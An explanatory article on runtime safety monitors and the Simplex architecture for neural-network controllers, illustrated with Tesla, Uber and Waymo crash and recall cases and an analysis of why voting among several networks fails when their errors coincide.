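# Safety monitors for neural-network outputs that are wrong but pass voting and confidence checks

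## The problem and the parts of the system

A safety monitor watches a machine under automatic control and decides, many times a second, whether the main controller may stay in charge. If not, a simpler controller takes over. Engineers add a monitor when they cannot prove beforehand that the main controller is correct. This is usually the case when the controller contains a deep neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules. Using checks and intervention to keep a system safe during operation is called runtime assurance, and engineers have proposed or used it for cars, aircraft, robots and medical devices.

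Some of the errors a monitor has to catch are not detected by the software's own checks. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road, and an overturned truck lies across the lane 60 metres ahead. Three separately trained networks process the camera images. All three report a clear road, each with a confidence score above 0.95, and the car holds its speed. The camera and computers are working, and nobody has tampered with the car, its software or the truck.

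The controlled system, which control engineers call the plant, is the car, the road and whatever is on the road. The main controller is the software that normally drives the car, here built on the three networks. A network may issue the steering or braking command itself, or it may only supply the perception from which ordinary code computes the command. Either way, the parts form a loop in which sensors measure the situation, the controller computes a command, the brakes, motor and steering carry it out, and the sensors measure again. If the loop runs ten times a second, the car in the example travels two metres per pass. A wrong output on a single pass usually does little damage, because the next pass can correct it. Errors cause harm when they persist, or when the car has too little room left for the next pass to correct them in time.

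### Three causes of a harmful output

A harmful command can come from a broken component, an attacker, or a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. The road-vehicle industry has a separate standard for each.

Broken components fall under ISO 26262, a series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its vocabulary volume, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), limits the scope to hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems, which includes random hardware failures and systematic ones such as software bugs. Fault detectors mostly compare a component with a copy of itself or with a known limit. ISO gives the example of a system with two temperature sensors that switches to a safe state if their readings differ by 5 °C or more, which it treats as a fault. In the same example, the check fails when both sensors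 go wrong in the same way, because the difference stays below 5 °C and the system keeps running.

Attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE, 2021), which sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning. An intrusion detector looks for signs of intrusion, such as a program jumping to an instruction it should never reach from the previous one.

The overturned truck falls under ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers functional insufficiencies, meaning failures to do the intended job safely even though nothing is broken and nobody is attacking the system. The insufficiency may lie in the specification, which left a case out, or in the technical capability of a part. It does no harm until some feature of the scene, called the triggering condition, activates it. The standard gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign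 for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. In the truck scene, the triggering condition is a truck on its side, and the insufficiency is the networks' inability to recognise one. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. Its table of causes lists the insufficiencies of "artificial intelligence-based algorithms" in a separate row.

ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could count as a systematic fault, but the two are kept separate because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it. A network that labels an overturned truck as clear road does not violate a specification, because nobody wrote down which patterns of pixels make a truck. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists this lack of a well-defined specification first among the problems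 that machine learning brings to safety engineering.

It also explains why the error leaves no trace. Every multiplication inside the three networks comes out right, and the weights are the ones that training produced. A network normally runs the same sequence of arithmetic whatever picture it receives, so checks on memory, timing and program flow give the same result for the wrong answer as for the right one. An intrusion detector has nothing to find either. (It would miss some real attacks too. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines that an attacker paints on the road so that a network reads them as a lane, and the software stays untouched throughout. The border between attack and insufficiency is less clean on the road than in the standards.)

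Insufficiencies in perception come in several kinds. A dog crossing the road falls outside the categories of Cityscapes, a well-known collection of labelled street images, so a network trained only on those categories cannot label it correctly. Other objects belong to a known category but look unfamiliar, such as the overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the network was trained only on summer images. Fog, darkness and sensor noise degrade the image itself. Networks also make mistakes on ordinary inputs, and some out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, are harmless. Ferreira and colleagues therefore warn against equating the unfamiliar with the dangerous.

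### The Simplex architecture

The usual arrangement for using an untrusted controller is older than deep learning and began with factory managers who were afraid of software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused to install a better production process developed by a research department, because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped the whole line. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wanted a way to run new software on a live plant and tolerate any bugs it contained.

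Standard practice at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority output. Sha and colleagues pointed out that replication "provides no defense against design or implementation errors", since every copy contains the same mistake. Replication also makes the program hard to improve. If only one of three computers is upgraded, the other two outvote it, however good the upgrade, but if two are upgraded, any bug they share can determine the majority output.

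They had the computers vote on the plant's behavior instead of on the Controllers' commands. They divided the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (those with damage or injury) and hazardous states, which are neither. One computer controls the plant while the others monitor its behavior, and if most of them find that the plant has broken the agreed constraints, another computer takes over. Two controllers can therefore issue quite different commands and both be acceptable. They demonstrated this by balancing a pendulum upright and inviting the audience to rewrite the control software, inserting any bug they liked. The new code could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

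They called the design the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented it to control engineers, with a chip-making process (plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition) as the test case. The wider argument came in Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of that article, sets out the reliability model behind it:

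R = e^(−kCt/E)

Here R is the chance that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent developing it and k is a constant. If three teams split the same total effort equally, the reliability of each program drops from R to R³. If the programs fail independently, the majority is right with probability 3R⁶ − 2R⁹. For R = 0.90 this is 0.82, so one program developed with all the effort is more reliable than three that vote.

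According to the formula, the single program and the vote break even at R of about 0.956, and the vote does better above that point, so Foo overstates the result when it reports that the single program wins "nearly all the time". Safety-critical systems need reliability far above 0.956, so the case for voting in them depends almost entirely on the assumption that the programs fail independently. Foo notes that no method exists to ensure this independence.

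Sha recommended spending the effort on one simple, trustworthy core that guarantees the critical properties, and letting complex software do the rest. The 2001 scheme already puts neural networks on the complex side, as an example of a hard-to-verify technique. In a University of Illinois dissertation, Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

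*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) shows the idea in its simplest form with the example of sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a short verified routine checks that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person does the first sort in place of the unverified program.

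Physical control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. In Sha's approach, a command of unknown correctness is safe to execute as long as the simple controller can still handle the resulting state. The system blocks commands that might lead to a state outside that region and executes all others. Sha finds the same idea in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight control software should keep the aircraft within the limits of a second controller derived from the older, well-understood Boeing 747. Another of the paper's examples is a pump that gives morphine when a patient presses a button. The pump has to be safe even though the patient is a component that nobody can verify.

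A Simplex system has a main controller, a simpler, trusted backup controller, and a safety monitor that switches between them. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe, and the monitor has to switch to the backup before the system leaves that set. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which adapts the scheme to neural controllers, the backup in the traditional version stays in control permanently after the switch.

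### A design for networks

In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* (2020), Biondi, Nesti and colleagues at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa combined the older ideas for use with deep learning. They assume that complex networks are too untrustworthy to control a safety-critical system directly, so they separate the networks from the safety-critical parts of the same computer with a hypervisor (software that isolates programs sharing the same hardware). Only the safety-critical side can access the actuators. They also place several checks around the main controller, each for a different class of failure.

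| Block | What it examines | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Three networks and a vote | The networks' outputs, side by side | A wrong output from one network on an unusual input |
| Functional monitor | The main controller's output and the sensors on the protected side | A command that endangers the controlled system |
| Watchdog timer, part of the functional monitor | The arrival time of each output | A late or missing output, for instance after a crash |
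| Security monitor | How the software executes | A cyber-attack or intrusion |
| Health monitor | Running software, memory and attached devices | A software crash or hardware fault |
| Look-ahead simulator (optional) | A simulated future of the controlled system | A dangerous command, before the functional monitor would react |

The three networks take the same inputs and produce the same kind of output, but they may differ in internal design or training data. The hope is that if one network gets an unusual input wrong, the others will get it right. A scheduling layer bounds the networks' response time, and the watchdog's deadline is derived from that bound.

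The backup controller, which the paper calls the safe controller, takes over from the networks when other parts of the system detect a problem. Biondi and colleagues require it to keep the plant either fail-safe (stopped without harm) or fail-operational (still running, perhaps with reduced performance) for any input the sensors can produce. This is a demanding requirement for a component that is supposed to be simple. Unlike the traditional Simplex, the design also allows control to return to the networks, and the functional monitor decides when.

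Most of these blocks do not catch the error in the overturned-truck case. The vote receives three matching answers, so it passes on the command to hold speed. The watchdog does not fire because the outputs arrive on time. The security monitor finds no irregular execution, and the health monitor finds no fault. A confidence check, which rejects an output when the network's own score is too low, would not help either, because the scores are above 0.95. Ferreira and colleagues note that such scores cannot be used as they are to detect failures, since a network can be wrong with high confidence.

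That leaves the functional monitor and perhaps the simulator to catch the error. In this design, the high-resolution cameras connect only to the unprotected side, and the functional monitor uses simpler sensors and the command. If one of those sensors measures distance and detects the truck, the monitor can act because the command is to keep going and there is a solid object 60 metres ahead, even if it can't identify the object. If none of them detects the truck, the monitor has no evidence to act on, and the simulator may not help either, because a road simulated from the same networks' perception would also be clear.

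Nearly everything therefore depends on the functional monitor, which is the least finished part of the proposal. Biondi and colleagues call its design probably the most challenging task and a wide-open research question. In their view, existing methods either do not apply to complex plants or make the monitor so cautious that the networks are rarely left in control. They are optimistic because recognising a faulty command may take far simpler logic than computing a correct one. Their 2020 paper reports no experiments. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that members of the same group later built for an inverted pendulum and a small rover. They had to design the switching rule separately for each machine.

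The truck also shows why the rule has to involve the machine. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second needs about 33 metres to stop, ignoring brake delay. At 60 metres from the truck, the command to hold speed does no harm yet because the car can still stop in time. A little over a second later, at 33 metres, one more pass with the same command puts the truck inside the stopping distance. The networks can give identical outputs at both moments, with the same unanimous vote and scores. Voting only compares the outputs with one another, and a confidence check only compares a score with a threshold, so neither takes into account the car's speed, its brakes or the distance to the truck.

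## Accidents and recalls where nobody attacked the network

The overturned truck is an invented example, but real accidents have resembled it. Much of the public evidence concerns cars in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and publishes reports on them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, releases the reports that manufacturers file when they recall vehicles. Some of these documents describe cases in which the software drove the car into danger although the investigators or the manufacturer reported no broken part and no tampering.

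Investigators and manufacturers describe what the driving software detected and did, but usually not which parts of it were neural networks. Their timelines and defect descriptions include no confidence scores and no record of votes among redundant networks. The cases therefore show that automated driving software can issue a harmful command without an attacker or a hardware fault, but not that several networks agreed on the error with high confidence.

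The software may miss an object, misjudge what it is or where it is going, or perceive the scene correctly and choose the wrong action. A confidence score on perception can at best expose a miss or a misjudgement. When the software perceives the scene correctly, a high score is justified even though the command can still be harmful.

### A truck that the car missed

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which tore off the roof and killed the driver. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic lane-keeping, and had last given it input 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, to raise the set speed. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*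 (2017) found no record that the software identified the truck. The cruise control had detected no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds, so it held the car's speed, and neither it nor the driver braked.

From that speed, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 91 metres to stop. The two drivers had a clear view of each other over about 345 metres, or up to 10.4 seconds at the car's speed. A witness saw the Tesla come over a rise before the truck began its turn, so the truck blocked the lane for only part of that time. The NTSB still concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

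The car's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were also switched on, but neither reacted. Tesla had designed both systems to use a camera and a radar to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the camera detected an object in the path but could not classify it as a vehicle, the car would brake only if the radar detected the object too. This rule works like a vote that must be unanimous, so it suppresses false alarms from either sensor, but a miss by either one prevents braking. The logs contain no detection event just before impact, so they don't show whether the camera, the radar or both missed the trailer. The images investigators recovered from the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event.

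The driver was the remaining check, but Autopilot detected hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes it was active. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation.

That probable cause does not include the software's failure to detect the truck. NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed the regulator's inquiry into 43,781 Teslas, found no defect in design or performance. None of the companies NHTSA contacted had designed the emergency braking in their cars up to model year 2016 to handle crossing traffic. On a test track, neither the Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to crossing traffic. The failure was almost purely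 a functional insufficiency, because the specification left out crossing trucks.

Nearly three years later, another Tesla under partial automation hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing one person, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

### A pedestrian whom the car detected and misjudged

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, had an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. It was travelling at about 20 metres per second, the same speed as the car in the overturned-truck example. Unlike the Tesla, it detected the obstacle early. Its radar registered the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about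 107 metres away. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened after the radar detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | None |
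| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking withheld for one second |
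| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Audible alert, plan for a gradual slowdown |

The software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. Each time her label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. Discarding them turned a perception error, the unstable label, into a wrong prediction. The software also treated unknown objects as stationary. It assigned destinations only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, though it could use other pedestrians' speed to predict a crossing if their label stayed the same for long enough. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers, although the company's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

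A confidence threshold applied to each label separately might have let all these labels through. A check that compared successive outputs could have detected the inconsistency, because the label had already changed several times with more than two seconds left.

Uber's braking rules made the effects of the late recognition worse. The software was not allowed to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or to increase the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software treated the situation as an emergency and withheld braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision after that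 second, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact.

Under these limits, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even without the one-second delay, the car could not have stopped in time, though it would have hit the woman at a lower speed.

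The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but both shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with this system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The result favours Volvo's own product and assumes ideal sensors, so it is better read as an upper estimate. Still, the factory system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, without a further one-second delay.

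NTSB reports two reasons why Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking system while Uber's software was driving. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake unit had no way to prioritize braking commands from two sources. In Simplex terms, the car had an untrusted main controller and something close to a monitor with a simple backup, but no switch between the two. The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she looked down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash. NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available while Uber's software was driving.

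### Scenes that the car understood and handled wrongly

The newest cases come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Its cars have no operator on board to correct the software's wrong decisions. Waymo wrote the recall reports itself, so they are authoritative about the software, but they are also a company's account of its own defect.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that nobody was injured. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, describing the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that might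 be too flooded to cross.

This is the clearest example of a correct detection followed by a wrong action. A check on whether the software had really detected water would have passed. The word "potentially" leaves open the possibility that the software was unsure how deep the water was and slowed down as a compromise between two readings of the scene. Even then, it lacked a rule that a car must stop short of water it may not be able to cross. A monitor could apply that rule to the software's own detection if there was still room to stop. Waymo's report does not give the car's speed or the distance at which it detected the water, and it does not describe any separate check on the decision. As an interim remedy, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely.

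The school-bus recall involved both a misjudgement and a wrong choice. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for such buses set off again too early. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. The cars had evidently recognised the buses, since they slowed down for them.

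NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the error to a feature that keeps Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had not caused this error until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus, and it gave moving off priority over waiting. The car should have waited even if it had been blocking the bus, and Waymo's fix corrected the priority. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

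Waymo points out that its cars' functions for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while they passed the buses. That is somewhat reassuring, but a simple monitor that intervenes only when a collision is close would not have stopped them, because nothing was in front of them yet, even though a child might have stepped out. A monitor with only a distance sensor could not even detect that the lights were flashing.

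On 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after Waymo had finished installing the fix, one of its cars in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these details as preliminary findings, and the investigation is still open. The software had referred the case to someone else, as designers want when a system is uncertain, and the car had stayed safely stopped until it received the answer. The remote worker was the last check and failed, as the people in that role had in Williston and Tempe.

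The errors in freeway work zones were more mixed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Its account, written weeks later with access to the logs, therefore does not establish whether the error was in perception, planning or both. The remedy improves recognition, changes the priorities and makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

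By 29 June Waymo had updated all 3,871 affected vehicles, but the problem returned. In November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", which came after the corrective actions that followed the May events, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that later that month the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and, in a separate recall, for failing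 to stay stopped for police hand signals.

The November entries may have had a different cause, so the recurrence doesn't prove that the June fix failed. Even so, it shows how hard it is to make the main controller safe by correcting one kind of scene at a time.

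## Why several networks can agree on the same wrong output

A designer can run several networks and let them vote instead of correcting one network scene by scene, hoping that they make different mistakes. Voting works well against random hardware faults, where one computer breaks while the others keep working. Its value against functional insufficiencies depends on how often the networks are wrong about the same input and how often their wrong outputs match.

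### How networks vote

When each network outputs a label, such as a traffic sign's meaning, the simplest rule is to accept a label only if more than half of the networks chose it. Gao, Wen and Machida, in *Safety-Aware Weighted Voting for N-version Traffic Sign Recognition System*, contrast this majority rule with plurality voting, which accepts the most common label even if it falls short of half. If five networks output 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a plurality vote returns 1 and a majority vote returns nothing. An empty result is useful for safety because it shows that the networks disagree, so the system can hand over to a backup.

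Weighted voting counts some networks' votes more than others. Soft voting adds up the scores the networks give each label and picks the label with the highest total, so a network's confidence acts as its voting weight. Suppose two networks read a sign as a speed limit of 20, with scores of 0.55 and 0.60, and put the rest of their scores on 70. A third network reads it as 70 with a score of 0.98 and puts the other 0.02 on 20. The majority label is 20, but the totals are 1.17 for 20 and 1.83 for 70, so soft voting picks 70 because of one very confident network.

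Networks rarely output exactly the same steering angle or braking force, so a vote on these values has to allow for small differences. One way to do this is to take the median. If three networks command 2, 3 and 30 degrees of steering, the median is 3, whereas the average is almost 12. As long as two of the three commands are right, the median stays within their range. It can still be right when two commands are wrong, if they err in opposite directions, since the median of −20, 2 and 30 is 2.

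A system can also compare outputs using a tolerance band, which treats them as agreeing if they differ by less than a set amount. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), give the example of the Airbus A310, whose slats and flaps are controlled by two separately written programs. If the programs' outputs differ by more than a threshold, the system disconnects after a preset delay. Comparing two outputs cannot show which program is wrong, but the aircraft can fly and land safely without the system, so detecting a failure is enough.

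These rules catch a broken computer or a mistake that only one network makes. Identical copies of a network share every mistake, just as replicated programs do, so the networks have to differ from one another.

### Why errors coincide

Suppose three networks are each wrong on a share p of inputs, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two networks err, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, so voting cuts the error rate from one input in 100 to about one in 3,400.

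Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens without the assumption of independence. They considered all the programs that different programmers might write to one specification, and picked versions from this population at random. The same reasoning applies to networks if the population is everything that a given training process might produce. Let θ(x) be the share of the population that fails on input x. Two versions picked at random then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

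P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so on average joint failures are at least as common as they would be under independence. The two rates match only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Keeping the teams apart does not remove the variance, because the derivation already assumes no copying, and errors still coincide on inputs that are hard for every team.

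Suppose that a network errs on a given input with probability θ, where θ is 0.9 for the 1% of inputs that are hard and 0.001 for the rest. A single network then errs on 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 of inputs, or about 1.0%. A majority of three is wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is 3(0.81) − 2(0.729) = 0.972 on a hard input and 0.000003 on an easy one. Averaged over all inputs, the majority is wrong about 0.97% of the time. If the networks' errors were independent, it would be wrong about 0.03% of the time.

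Voting barely reduces errors here. It removes nearly all the errors on easy inputs, but those were only a tenth of all errors, and it raises the failure rate on hard inputs from 90% to 97%. Adding networks makes the result slightly worse, with a majority of five wrong on about 0.99% of inputs. Whenever θ exceeds one half, the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single network.

Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting helps on average if θ stays at or below one half on practically every input, but the benefit can be much smaller than expected. In one of their examples, no input makes more than 10% of the versions fail, and a single version fails on an average of two inputs in 10,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas it would take five if the versions failed independently. They had to invent the distribution of θ because almost no data existed.

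The 0.97% in the worked example counts every input on which at least two of the three networks are wrong. Eckhardt and Lee treated all such cases as failures, whether or not the wrong outputs matched, because they assumed that nothing could take over safely. A Simplex system has a backup, so it can react when two networks are wrong but choose different labels, since no label then has a majority. A vote on labels fails silently only when the wrong labels match, so 0.97% is an upper limit for silent failures. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the lane is clear, wrong networks always agree because there is only one wrong answer, so the silent failure rate reaches that limit. This is the case for the three networks that miss an overturned truck.

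### Programs that people wrote separately

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

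Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The specification required programs to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding caused wrong answers in borderline cases. Programs from different universities also had such faults in common, so a shared teacher does not explain them.

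The experiment refutes independence more clearly than it refutes voting. Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing a test if any of its 241 results was wrong. All but one of those results were intermediate steps, so programs that failed together did not necessarily give the same wrong answer. At most eight programs failed on the same test, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson warned that the result covered one application and did not show that voting never works.

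*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews work on AI-written software and reports that a vote among three agent-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also reports that combining different language models made their failures less correlated, but delivered less than half of the reliability gain predicted for independent failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses the term "redundancy effectiveness" for the fraction of the predicted gain that voting delivers.

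### Networks that share errors

Engineers can't find a fault shared by trained networks by reading code, so they have to use test results to measure how much the networks' errors overlap. For classifiers that can refuse to answer, engineers use three measures for each pair: double faults (both are wrong), double rejections (both refuse) and disagreement (their outputs differ). Double faults matter most for safety. Two classifiers can disagree often and still share dangerous mistakes, and their separate accuracy figures don't show this.

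Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, measured the overlap in errors between networks that read handwritten digits, using 10,000 test images. Their voter accepted a digit only if two networks agreed on it. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, trained three networks of different designs on the same set of traffic-sign photographs and tested them on about 6,300 other photographs. The table compares the joint errors with what would be expected if the networks erred independently.

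| Networks | Error rate of each | Joint errors if independent | Joint errors measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional digit readers (Doran and Reif) | 0.42%, 0.49% | 0.002% | 0.21%, with the same wrong digit |
| A convolutional and a fully connected digit reader (Doran and Reif) | 0.42%, 1.60% | 0.007% | 0.19%, with the same wrong digit |
| Three traffic-sign networks, at least two wrong (Gao and colleagues) | 5.83%, 2.63%, 1.87% | 0.3% | At least 2.1% |

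The two convolutional digit readers agreed on the same wrong digit about 100 times as often as two independent networks would both be wrong. Voting still caught half of the better network's errors, but it gave no answer on 0.46% of the images. The counts are small (0.21% is 21 images), but chance can hardly explain a roughly hundredfold difference.

In the traffic-sign test, the majority vote was right on 97.88% of the images, slightly less than the best single network's 98.13%. This was partly because the system used the weakest network's label when all three networks gave different labels. The final label could still be wrong only if at least two networks were wrong, so two or more networks were wrong on at least 2.1% of the images.

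A weighted soft vote did better, with 98.40%. It made 11 severe errors, such as reading a limit of 30 as 80, compared with 17 each for the majority vote and the best single network. Gao and colleagues based the weights on how dangerous each network's errors had been on a separate set of images. The best network received 0.573 of the total weight, more than the other two together, so its label would always win a weighted vote on labels alone.

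How often networks agree on a wrong label depends on the task. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers, ranging from a random forest to a transformer, to identify land cover in a hyperspectral image of farmland with 204 wavelengths recorded per pixel. All ten misclassified 1,779 of the 39,191 test pixels, and 83% of those wrong predictions mislabelled one particular class as another. The two classes have similar spectra, and none of the architectures resolved the ambiguity. The result comes from a single scene, and all ten classifiers learned from the same training pixels.

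Language models show the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. These percentages are weak evidence about cameras on cars, but they show that adding voters does not prevent errors when the models tend to choose the same wrong answer.

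### How far diversity helps

Supporters of voting can reply that most of these networks were too similar because they learned from the same data and received the same input. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes three separately engineered sensing subsystems, each based on a different technology, that decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, the majority misses it with probability at most 3cp². The 3 is the number of pairs of subsystems, and c is how many times more often two subsystems may miss the same danger than they would if their errors were independent.

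This makes testing feasible. Checking the whole system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, according to the 2017 paper. If c is 1, each subsystem only has to achieve about one miss in 55,000 hours for the majority to achieve one in a billion hours. The paper argues that c can be this low because some pairs of sensors have "completely non-correlated errors".

The formula is sound, but the usefulness of its bound depends on the value of c. In the worked example with hard inputs, c is about 81, which gives a bound of 2.4%, worse than the error rate of a single network. Training can also raise c. If it removes the ordinary errors but leaves those on hard inputs, the networks become more accurate and their remaining errors overlap more. If all the networks fail on exactly the same inputs, c equals 1/p and voting does not reduce the error rate. There are signs that more accurate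 models do share more errors in practice. Faghih and colleagues found an average error overlap of 0.47 between pairs of classifiers, but 0.54 among the four best, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also reports that errors are more correlated between more accurate models.

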